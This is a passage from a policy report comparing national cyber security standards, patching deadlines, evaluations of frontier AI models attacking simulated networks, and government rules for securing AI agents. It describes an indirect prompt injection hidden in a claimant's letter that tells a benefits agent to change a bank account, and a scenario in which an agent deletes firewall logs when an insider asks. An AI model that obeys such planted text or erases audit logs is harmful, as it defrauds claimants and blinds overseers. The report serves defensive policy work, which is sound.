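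For example, a department has not achieved the outcome on managing vulnerabilities if it does not know which publicly known flaws affect an important system. It has partially achieved the outcome if it tracks those flaws and promptly deals with the ones outsiders can reach, but leaves temporary workarounds in place on internal systems for a long time. To achieve it in full, the department must also deal promptly with internal flaws and regularly test for weaknesses.

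Government profiles turn these judgements into a minimum standard by setting the result a department needs for each outcome. Some outcomes need only be partially achieved. GovAssure, the government's assurance process, uses a Baseline profile for most of the systems it examines and an Enhanced profile for those that face greater threats. As with the Essential Eight, a department fails to meet its profile if it misses the target for even one outcome. But the British targets vary from one outcome to the next, and each result depends on an assessor's judgement. If New Zealand later sets different minimum levels for different standards, it will have something close to a profile.

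Cyber Essentials is a much smaller British certification scheme. It covers five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and malware protection. The organisation answers a questionnaire, which an outside certification body checks, and renews the certificate each year. Cyber Essentials Plus adds hands-on testing. The government requires a certificate for some of its contracts, which makes the scheme useful for checking suppliers. It is a poor substitute for the CAF in a large department because it does not test whether the organisation can detect an intruder or recover from an attack.

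### Patching one internet-facing system

Patching shows how much these rules differ in practice. Suppose a supplier releases a patch for a critical flaw in an internet-facing gateway that staff use to log in from home, and attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

In Australia the department has 48 hours from a patch's release to apply it if the supplier rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists. For other flaws in online services, it has two weeks. Both limits are the same at Levels One and Two, so a department that moves from Level One to Level Two does not have to patch its gateway any faster. ASD introduced the 48-hour limit for critical flaws in the November 2023 update, after assessing how long attackers were taking to exploit vulnerabilities (ASD, 2023).

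Both limits run from the release of the patch. On a literal reading, a department planning to patch a flaw not rated critical within two weeks is already three days late if someone publishes a working exploit on day five.

New Zealand has the same two-day limit, but with much less force. The patching standard lists it among the suggested actions for critical patches on externally facing systems, and the New Zealand Information Security Manual says agencies "should" apply critical patches as soon as possible, preferably within two days. Level 2, the minimum, contains no time limit. An agency that ranks its patches, approves them properly and can undo them would meet it even if it left the gateway unpatched for a month.

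In Britain, the CAF calls for prompt action without setting a deadline. Cyber Essentials allows 14 days to fix critical and high-risk flaws, and since April 2026 an organisation that misses this limit automatically fails certification.

In the United States, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June. It replaced the 2021 directive that created the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and an older directive on internet-accessible systems. The older directive gave agencies 15 days to fix internet-accessible flaws, according to the software company Automox. CISA kept the catalogue but stopped treating every entry alike. It explained that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

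Agencies now answer four yes-or-no questions about each flaw: whether the catalogue lists it, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain total control. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from CERT/CC, a software security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out all 16 combinations of answers.

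| In the catalogue | Attack can be automated | Attacker's control | Time limit for an exposed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus forensic triage |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days |

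If the gateway flaw is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control, the agency has three days to fix it. It must also carry out forensic triage, a quick investigation of whether someone has already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder who got in earlier. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance says agencies should collect evidence before they patch, starting with data in memory that would be lost if the machine were switched off. They should analyse the evidence on the second day and produce a report by the end of the third. None of the Australian, New Zealand or British patching rules described here includes a similar check.

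An agency can sometimes get more time by taking a system off the internet. If attackers could automate the exploitation of a flaw and gain total control, disconnecting the system extends the limit from three days to 60, provided the flaw is not in the catalogue. If it is in the catalogue, the limit stays at three days, because an attacker who entered the network by another route could still exploit it.

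*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, called the time limits "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also made the fair points that agencies may struggle to tell whether an attack can be automated, and that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch. Its criticism that the guidance does not cover flaws under attack before they enter the catalogue is less convincing, because an unlisted flaw can still have a three-day limit if the other three answers are bad enough.

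CISA's figures suggest that the three-day limit will rarely apply. At one large agency it analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell under that limit and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, CyberScoop reported. This is only one agency, and the three-day share could grow if attackers automate more of their work. Three days is also much faster than organisations usually manage. The same article cites a Verizon report in which they took a median of 43 days to fix catalogue flaws completely in 2025.

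Agencies must begin following the new limits by 7 December 2026, but CISA set very short deadlines before then. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that agencies had until that Thursday to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

Cloud suppliers face a firmer penalty than agencies do. The 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, will revoke a service's certification if the supplier is not following matching rules by 7 March 2027. It also requires suppliers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary.

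The table below compares the rules for the gateway, with a critical flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

| Rules | Time limit | Force |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand minimum standards, Level 2 | None | Two days is a suggested action |
| New Zealand Information Security Manual | Preferably 2 days | Recommended control |
| Essential Eight, Levels One to Three | 48 hours | Required for the level, with documented exceptions |
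| UK Cyber Assessment Framework | "Promptly" | Assessor's judgement |
| UK Cyber Essentials | 14 days | Missing it means failing certification |
| US Directive 26-04 | 3 days in most cases, otherwise 14 | Binding on civilian agencies |

### Fixed lists and judged outcomes

With a fixed list, technicians know what to do and ministers can compare departments. A 48-hour limit needs no interpretation, and a department that took 60 hours knows it missed the limit. The list also helps security chiefs argue for funding, because a specific unmet requirement is harder to dismiss than a general warning about risk.

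However, organisations often keep working to lists that have gone out of date. The current Essential Eight model still tells them to disable Internet Explorer 11 and remove Adobe Flash Player, both discontinued. One of its eight strategies covers Microsoft Office macros, but none is dedicated to cloud services. ASD states that it designed the Essential Eight for internet-connected office networks and that other measures may suit mobile devices or industrial equipment better. A department that has moved most of its work to the cloud can spend a year raising its score without improving the security of the systems that now hold its data.

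Outcome-based standards are more adaptable. A tax office and a weather service can satisfy the CAF in different ways, and an assessor can take account of a new kind of attack without waiting for the NCSC to revise the text. But these standards are harder to apply consistently, because two assessors may disagree about whether ten days is prompt for the gateway patch. Departments also need people skilled enough to make and defend such judgements, and an official comparing two departments cannot easily tell whether their results differ because of their security or because of their assessors.

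New Zealand's standards have some of the weaknesses of both fixed lists and outcome-based standards. They have the levels and scores of a fixed list, but many of the requirements are as open to interpretation as an outcome. For example, Level 2 requires that "management is supportive of response planning initiatives", and an auditor would struggle to disprove an agency's claim that it meets this requirement. The NCSC left the requirements open because it wanted agencies to keep the products and processes they already use. Moving the two-day patching limit from the suggested actions into Level 2 would give agencies at least one requirement they could measure.

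Australia is moving towards an outcomes-based approach. ASD introduced its ASD Essentials guidance in June after growing concern that the Essential Eight no longer reflected how organisations use cloud services and rented software (Tarre, 2026, *Australia replaces Essential Eight with new Essentials*). ASD will retire the Essential Eight within two years, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) describes the change as a shift from tick-box security to a focus on real-world risks.

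Organisations will also report their security area by area instead of working up through maturity levels, iTnews reports in *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. The department with seven strategies at Level Two and one at Level One would then show one weak area instead of being rated Level One overall. This gives the department's managers more information, but it leaves ministers and outsiders without a single number to compare. The insurance broker Lockton says the outcome-based guidance could also change how insurers and brokers judge cyber risk, according to Cueto (2026) in *ASD Essentials shifts cyber focus from controls to proof*.

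The 48-hour patching limit could stay in the Information Security Manual (ISM) after the Essential Eight has gone, because ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* matches each Essential Eight requirement to an ISM control. The PSPF refers to Maturity Level Two by name, so Home Affairs will have to write a new minimum into the PSPF before ASD withdraws the old one.

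## Whether basic controls are enough when attacks speed up

A 48-hour patching limit fully protects a system only if attackers need more than 48 hours to exploit the flaw. The cyber agencies accept that frontier AI is shortening that time but still advise organisations to rely mainly on familiar controls. Kendall and Jarvis, the British ministers who wrote to business leaders in April, said the steps to take were "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats".

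### The agencies' argument

The advice depends on a judgement about how attackers use AI. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the British agency's annual review, says AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, efficiency and scale. If they still look for the same weaknesses, the same controls should stop them. A stolen password alone won't get past phishing-resistant MFA, whether a person or an AI agent uses it, and nobody can attack a server over the internet once its owner has disconnected it.

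Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blamed organisations for tolerating weaknesses for too long. He said attackers could now find and exploit old vulnerabilities on a once unimaginable scale, although AI had not "invented new ways to attack us" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

The attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn mostly support this view. The agency said in November that best practice would have prevented nearly all of them, and Martin reported that the attack frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI added speed and thoroughness. Attackers can now find in minutes an access key that might once have lain forgotten for years. Large institutions are vulnerable too. One of the frameworks, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

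However, the NCSC can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. It described the current frameworks as easy to detect, so its sample probably leaves out quieter attackers. It also warned that future frameworks might put more effort into stealth. Because many attackers use cheap open models, their attacks do not show what the strongest models can do.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures that directly with two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. In a cyber range, the model has to carry out a long series of steps in a simulated network and recover when one fails.

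AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts.

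These networks were easy targets because AISI gave the model access at the start, provided no defenders or defensive tools, and did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Experts reviewed its security design, which follows many standard defensive practices. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for models to find. Two OpenAI models still solved it the first time AISI used it, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December.

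| Range | Planted route | Defences | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | No active defenders or defensive tools | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, later version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Yes | No active defenders or defensive tools | Later version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | Automated controls, no active defenders | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 finished runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

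Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%. Even a rate of 78%, which would still be alarming at that price, would give it about a 5% chance of twelve successes in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

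Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also lists several qualifications to the result. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. They therefore started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. However, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a pass shows only that a model can do at least that much.

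Zero Energy is the best evidence that good preventive controls may not keep out the newest models. It is much weaker evidence about the basics as a whole, because New Zealand's ten standards and the UK's Cyber Assessment Framework also include detection and response. The models spent a median of 15 hours or more inside a network that no one was monitoring. A security team that noticed them in the second hour could have disconnected the machines they were using.

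Results from Irregular, an outside evaluator, suggest that detection still works. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% respectively for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's findings, since the two evaluators used different targets and may define "hardened" differently.

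In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. A model that is better at exploitation mainly shortens the time a department has to fix a flaw after it becomes public. A model that is better at discovery also finds flaws that have no patch yet, so faster patching alone is not enough.

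### How quickly the ability is growing

AISI measures progress by the length of task that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. If the doubling time is T months, task length grows in a year by a factor of:

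G = 2^(12/T)

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Kendall and Jarvis's letter, April 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |

The ministers' figure implies considerably faster growth than AISI's February estimate, although the two look close. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both of AISI's trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. That estimate uses a 50% success rate and tests with ten security professionals, so it is not directly comparable with AISI's, but it independently supports the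 general pace.

The estimates are rough because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what models can do without that limit. Still, the trend does not depend on a single release, since the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

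These estimates can help departments decide how often to review their cyber risk. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will double about two and a half times between annual reviews. The estimates do not show how fast real break-ins will increase, because a model that can complete tasks twice as long will not necessarily break into twice as many networks.

### More flaws and less time to fix them

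The French technology site Clubic (2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share sounds reassuring, but it applies to a much larger total. Suppose the count reached exactly 100,000 on 15 November, the 319th day of the year. At that pace the year would end with about 114,000 flaws:

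100,000 × 365 / 319 ≈ 114,000

114,000 × 0.014 ≈ 1,600 exploited flaws

The 2025 total was below 50,000, so the same share gives fewer than 700 exploited flaws that year. Even with no change in that share, security teams would have gone from handling fewer than two newly exploited flaws a day to more than four.

This seems to conflict with British officials' report on 3 November that the number of vulnerabilities was surging without a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two claims may be about different things. A flaw counts as exploited after one confirmed attack, however many organisations the attackers hit, and attackers may not exploit some of the flaws recorded in the autumn until 2027. The calculation therefore indicates how many flaws need urgent repair, but not how many departments suffer a breach.

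An individual department has to worry only about flaws in software it runs. Suppose ten of the year's exploited flaws affect its internet-facing systems. For each one, let P be the hours it takes to install a patch after release, and E the hours before attackers start using the flaw. The time during which they can get in is:

exposure = max(0, P − E)

| When attacks begin | Patched in 14 days | Patched in 48 hours | Patched in 12 hours |
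|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days after the patch | 216 hours exposed | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day after the patch | 312 | 24 | 0 |
| 6 hours after the patch | 330 | 42 | 6 |
| 3 days before the patch | 408 | 120 | 84 |

A department that takes the full 48 hours Australia allows to patch a flaw is not exposed if attackers need five days to exploit it. If they need only six hours, it is exposed for 42 hours per flaw while still complying with the rule. Ten such flaws in a year would add up to 420 hours of exposure, or 17.5 days, if the periods do not overlap.

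Prompt patching still helps a lot. In the six-hour case, patching in 48 hours instead of 14 days cuts the exposure by 87%. But it no longer eliminates the exposure, so the department needs another way to protect the service for the remaining 42 hours. It could put the service behind a login gateway, limit what an intruder can reach from it, or have staff ready to disconnect it at night. These are also established controls, but a department that measures its security mainly by patching times may have neglected them.

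The last row of the table is harder to deal with because attackers start before a patch exists, so even a department that installs patches immediately is exposed for three days. Taking unnecessary systems off the internet helps in every row because it reduces the number of flaws that outsiders can reach.

### The NCSC's response in December

The NCSC published a post on the same day as AISI's Zero Energy results. It asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)" and to monitor them continuously, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC also recommended taking systems off the internet unless they need to be there, and moving many of the rest behind identity checks or a private network. Owners should replace or remove any internet-facing legacy system they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume an attacker may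 already be inside it.

The NCSC says this advice is not new, which is true of the kinds of control it lists but not of the required speed. Cyber Essentials still allows 14 days to fix serious flaws, so an organisation can hold a valid certificate while patching far more slowly than the NCSC now recommends. Patching within hours needs staff on call, automatic updates and a quick way to undo a patch that breaks something, which a small public body may be unable to afford even if it knows what the control requires.

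The NCSC warned against treating the Zero Energy results as evidence that AI can already break into every well-defended organisation, KBY Technologies reported. But it considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British corporate networks, particularly those that do not meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, it added, although detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

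OpenAI's safeguards offer only temporary protection. AISI tested the models with those safeguards off, so its results don't reflect what an ordinary customer can do with them. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In earlier tests, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The NCSC expects open models to become about as capable as the Zero Energy models during 2027. It also warned that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, so accountable heads may have to reconsider residual risks they have already accepted.

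### Using AI for defence

If attackers can act within hours, defenders may need AI just to carry out basic controls on time. The British government has tried this on its own systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. The government said in October that it would extend the programme. The reason for testing on real systems, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), is that simulated ones give only a limited understanding of how the models perform in practice.

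*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre used frontier AI in internal hackathons to find more than 400 software flaws that public bodies then patched. In a similar two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for incorrect settings in a test copy of their own research platform, and fixed several real problems.

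The total of 1,000 does not show how serious the flaws were, or how many an ordinary scan would have found. The word "potential" also leaves unclear how many an attacker could have exploited. AI minister Kanishka Narayan used another figure even more loosely, applying the monitoring service's faster repair of one class of internet domain flaw to "identified weaknesses" in general. The pilots do show that departments can act on what the models find, which matters more than the exact count.

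Using AI to find flaws is relatively safe because a person can check each result before changing anything. Letting AI respond to an attack by itself is riskier. Martin reported that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can usually try again if an agent makes a mistake, but people may go without money if a department's defensive agent wrongly disconnects the benefits system.

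This supports the Australian Signals Directorate's order of work, which puts the basics before AI-assisted defence. A department that cannot patch the flaws it already knows about gains little from a tool that finds hundreds more. The order makes more sense for AI that acts on its own than for AI that helps with the basics, such as finding forgotten servers or correcting settings, as in AISI's two-week exercise. A department with a poor inventory might benefit from that help sooner than one with a good inventory.

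Flaws are harder to fix when they are in someone else's software. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix. Some of the others may have fixes that the ledger does not show yet, and maintainers need time to check each report and write a patch that does not break anything.

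Horne said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 in a month. Each patch creates work for the departments that use the software. Small projects run by volunteers are likely to take longer to fix flaws. Until a patch exists, a department that depends on one of these projects can restrict access to the software, monitor it for signs of an intruder or stop using it.

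## Rules for the AI systems that governments use themselves

Any AI system that a department uses, whether to find software flaws or to help with casework, is another system it has to secure. Six Five Eyes cyber agencies say in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, that organisations should do this within their existing security frameworks, because AI runs on hardware, software and networks like any other technology. They also warn that governance designed for people does not always work for AI agents. Governments have since added rules specific to AI, mostly as advice.

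### Where ordinary controls fall short

A language model receives instructions and data together as text. If it reads a letter, email or web page containing a hidden instruction, it may act as though the department using it had written that instruction. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. Ordinary software can keep instructions separate from data. For example, when a visitor searches a website's database for a name, the developer can write the command in advance and leave a slot for the name, so the database never runs the visitor's text as a command.

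The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) recommends separate slots for database queries but has no equally reliable remedy for AI. It says that checking, cleaning and marking off retrieved text can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. A department therefore has to assume that a hidden instruction will sometimes work, and limit the damage it could do.

Test results also go out of date sooner with AI. A conventional program usually handles the same input the same way until somebody changes its code or settings. According to the joint guidance, an agent may respond differently to identical prompts and behave differently during an evaluation. The supplier of a hosted model can also replace the model while the department's own software stays the same.

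An AI agent needs access rights to do its work, and an attacker who can influence the agent can misuse them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted account took every action. Ordinary access controls check whether an account is allowed to take an action, but not whether an outsider prompted the action.

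### Australia's rules

The Department of Home Affairs addressed staff use first, in its October 2025 advisory *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The advisory limits government bodies to approved or vetted providers when they use generative AI with OFFICIAL information. The certified hosts include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Before using any provider apart from OpenAI, Anthropic and the certified hosts, a body must assess it for foreign ownership, control or influence under a 2024 direction.

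The provider list determines which companies' products a department may use, but it does not limit what an agent may do. A department could buy an agent from an approved company and let it edit every file the department holds. To control what agents may do, Home Affairs relies on the existing process for authorising technology, in PSPF Requirements 0086 to 0088. Home Affairs also says departments must consider relevant ASD guidance when they approve a tool, which gives that guidance some indirect force.

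The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets Australian government policy on using technology, wrote the companion guidance for chatbots that anyone can open in a browser. In *Managing access to public generative AI tools*, it asks agencies to adapt the advice to their own risks. In *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, it confirms that staff may enter OFFICIAL information if their agency's policies allow it.

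In July, the PSPF's binding annual release, Release 2026, added training on AI use. Home Affairs had previously covered this training in the advisory, which told bodies to include the handling of classified information. Training can stop an employee from pasting a sensitive file into a chatbot, but it does little to control an agent that runs unattended.

The most detailed rules are in the Information Security Manual (ISM). The table shows how the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) expanded them, based on its notices *December 2025 changes* (2025), *March 2026 changes* (2026) and *September 2026 changes* (2026). The June entries come from *ISM June 2026 Changes* (2026), by the Australian security assessor Cybernion, and IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*.

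| Release | Main additions on AI |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A policy on using AI, checks on where models and training data come from, detailed permissions, and limits on queries |
| March 2026 | No training of models on an organisation's data without consent, and no unapproved agents on private devices used for sensitive work |
| June 2026 | Human approval for risky actions, a baseline of expected behaviour, and AI-assisted detection and testing |
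| September 2026 | A separate identity for each agent, a register of agents, the minimum set of tools, and central logs of what agents do |

*Using the cyber security framework* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) describes the manual as ASD's "considered advice", which organisations apply through their own risk management. A department selects and tailors the controls for each system, so leaving one out does not automatically break a rule. The AI controls are also not part of the Essential Eight, as IDM points out, so a department can reach Maturity Level Two, the level the PSPF requires, without applying any of them.

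On 13 July, ASD published guidance on harnesses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact on cyber security* (2026). A harness is the software around a model that turns it into an agent, for example by supplying it with documents and running the tools it requests. It matters for security because it can contain ordinary code that blocks an action whatever text the model has read. Several of the September controls depend on such limits.

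ASD also recommends isolating agents used for cyber defence and giving them more autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

### British, American and European standards

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from its design to the disposal of its data and models. Unlike most general cyber standards, the code covers keeping records of prompts as well as software, and retesting a system after a major model update. The government's accompanying *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers to earlier NCSC guidelines on building AI securely.

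ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard is voluntary, but it gives buyers a recognised document to cite in contracts, and a supplier that signs such a contract has to comply.

British departments can also make their own binding rules. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* (2026) applies to the department and its suppliers, and uses "must" to mark requirements. The UK government's *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2023) tells central departments to identify and manage the risks of AI in their commercial work. As an information note, it has less force than a contract term.

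In the United States, NIST released a draft Cyber AI Profile in December 2025, according to Borden Ladner Gervais' *NIST Issues Draft Of Cybersecurity Framework Profile For Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It helps organisations set priorities but does not specify technical settings.

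NIST's control overlays could have more force than the profile, because federal agencies already have to choose their security controls from NIST's catalogue. An overlay selects and adapts controls from that catalogue for a particular type of system. NIST proposed five in August 2025, including one for single AI agents and one for groups of agents.

American agencies also have rules for the information they put into AI. In March, ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the handling of classified information, issued a notice on classified and controlled unclassified information. The office acknowledged that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can develop guidance and risk policies. Some departments have added their own rules. *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (McMaster, 2026) supplements OMB's government-wide memorandum with terms for the Department of the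 Interior.

The European Union's AI Act makes cyber security a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which can include those used to decide who gets public benefits. A draft European standard, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, describes how to protect these systems against corrupted training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

### An agent in a case-management system

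Suppose an Australian department that pays disability benefits wants an AI agent to read claimants' letters, add a summary of each to the case file and draft replies. One letter contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the claimant's bank account number with another.

| Step | Main Australian rules | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the data | PSPF classification policy; October 2025 advisory | Policy binding; advisory covers OFFICIAL information only |
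| Approve the system | PSPF Requirements 0086 to 0088; AI impact assessment | Binding, though the assessment covers only in-scope uses |
| Limit access | ISM-2156 to ISM-2158 | Recommended |
| Keep logs | ISM-2133 and ISM-2159 | Recommended |
| Require human approval | ISM-2113 | Recommended, without a list of actions |
| Agree supplier terms | 2024 direction on foreign ownership; ISM-2103, ISM-2124 and ISM-2125 | Direction binding; controls recommended |
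| Check again after a model update | ISM-2114 and ISM-2118 | Recommended, but neither mentions model updates |

**Classification.** The department first checks how the data is classified, because that limits which tools the department can use. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that, under the Department of Finance's staff guidance, the data's classification determines which tool an employee may use, whatever the task.

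Disability files contain medical and financial details, so many will be OFFICIAL: Sensitive, a marking above OFFICIAL. The October 2025 advisory does not cover them, so the department cannot rely on it for permission. A June control in ASD's manual would disable direct access to public data sources for AI applications that process "classified data". But Australian policy treats OFFICIAL: Sensitive as sensitive, not classified, and ASD writes "sensitive or classified" elsewhere in the manual when it means both. Read literally, the control does not protect these files. The department should still cut off the agent's internet access, because the agent does not need the web to summarise a letter.

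The joint guidance is a bigger obstacle, because the six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and this task is plainly sensitive. Yet ASD marks its September agent controls as applicable to systems at every level up to TOP SECRET, so it evidently expects some bodies to use agents with sensitive information. The joint guidance is voluntary, so the department can go ahead, but whoever approves the system should record why the department is not following it.

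According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), the department must also complete an impact assessment before deployment if the use is in scope. The assessment covers security as well as fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and human-centred values. The agency's technical standard for AI applies whether a department builds or buys a system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Transformation Agency adopted technical standard for government's use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

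**Least privilege.** ASD recommends that an agent have only the tools it needs, and that each action fall within both the permissions of the user who invoked it and the agent's own permissions for the task. If U is the set of things the user may do and A is the set the agent may do, the agent's effective permissions are:

E = U ∩ A

A caseworker may be able to read and edit 60 cases and change the bank details in them. An AI agent working on one of those cases can be limited to reading it, adding a note and drafting a reply. A hidden instruction to change the bank account would then fail, even though the caseworker could make that change, and the agent could not copy details from the other 59 files.

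The agent could still write a false summary, because adding notes is one of its tasks. A caseworker who trusts the summary might then change the account by hand. Least privilege prevents the agent from making the change directly, but staff need to check the original letter.

The rule is also incomplete for an agent that starts automatically. If incoming post triggers the agent overnight, no user has invoked it, and ASD does not say whose permissions should replace U. The department could create a restricted role for overnight work. Running the agent under an administrator's account would be easier to set up but remove most of the protection.

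**Logging.** Each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of staff and other agents, so that investigators can tell whether a caseworker or an agent wrote a note. A register should list each agent's owner, purpose, accounts, tools and data. ASD also recommends keeping central logs of every tool an agent uses, every external request it makes and every output it produces. The joint guidance adds that agents should not be able to write to logs. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs security patches also deletes firewall logs when a malicious insider asks it to.

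In another control, ASD recommends securely deleting all prompts and outputs when a chat session is removed from an AI application. This complicates record-keeping because ASD's logging control calls for keeping outputs in enough detail to investigate an incident, and a benefits department may also have to keep material that influenced a decision. IDM notes that bodies will have to reconcile deletion with their legal and record-keeping duties. The department should decide before launch which exchanges belong in the case file and how long to keep the security logs.

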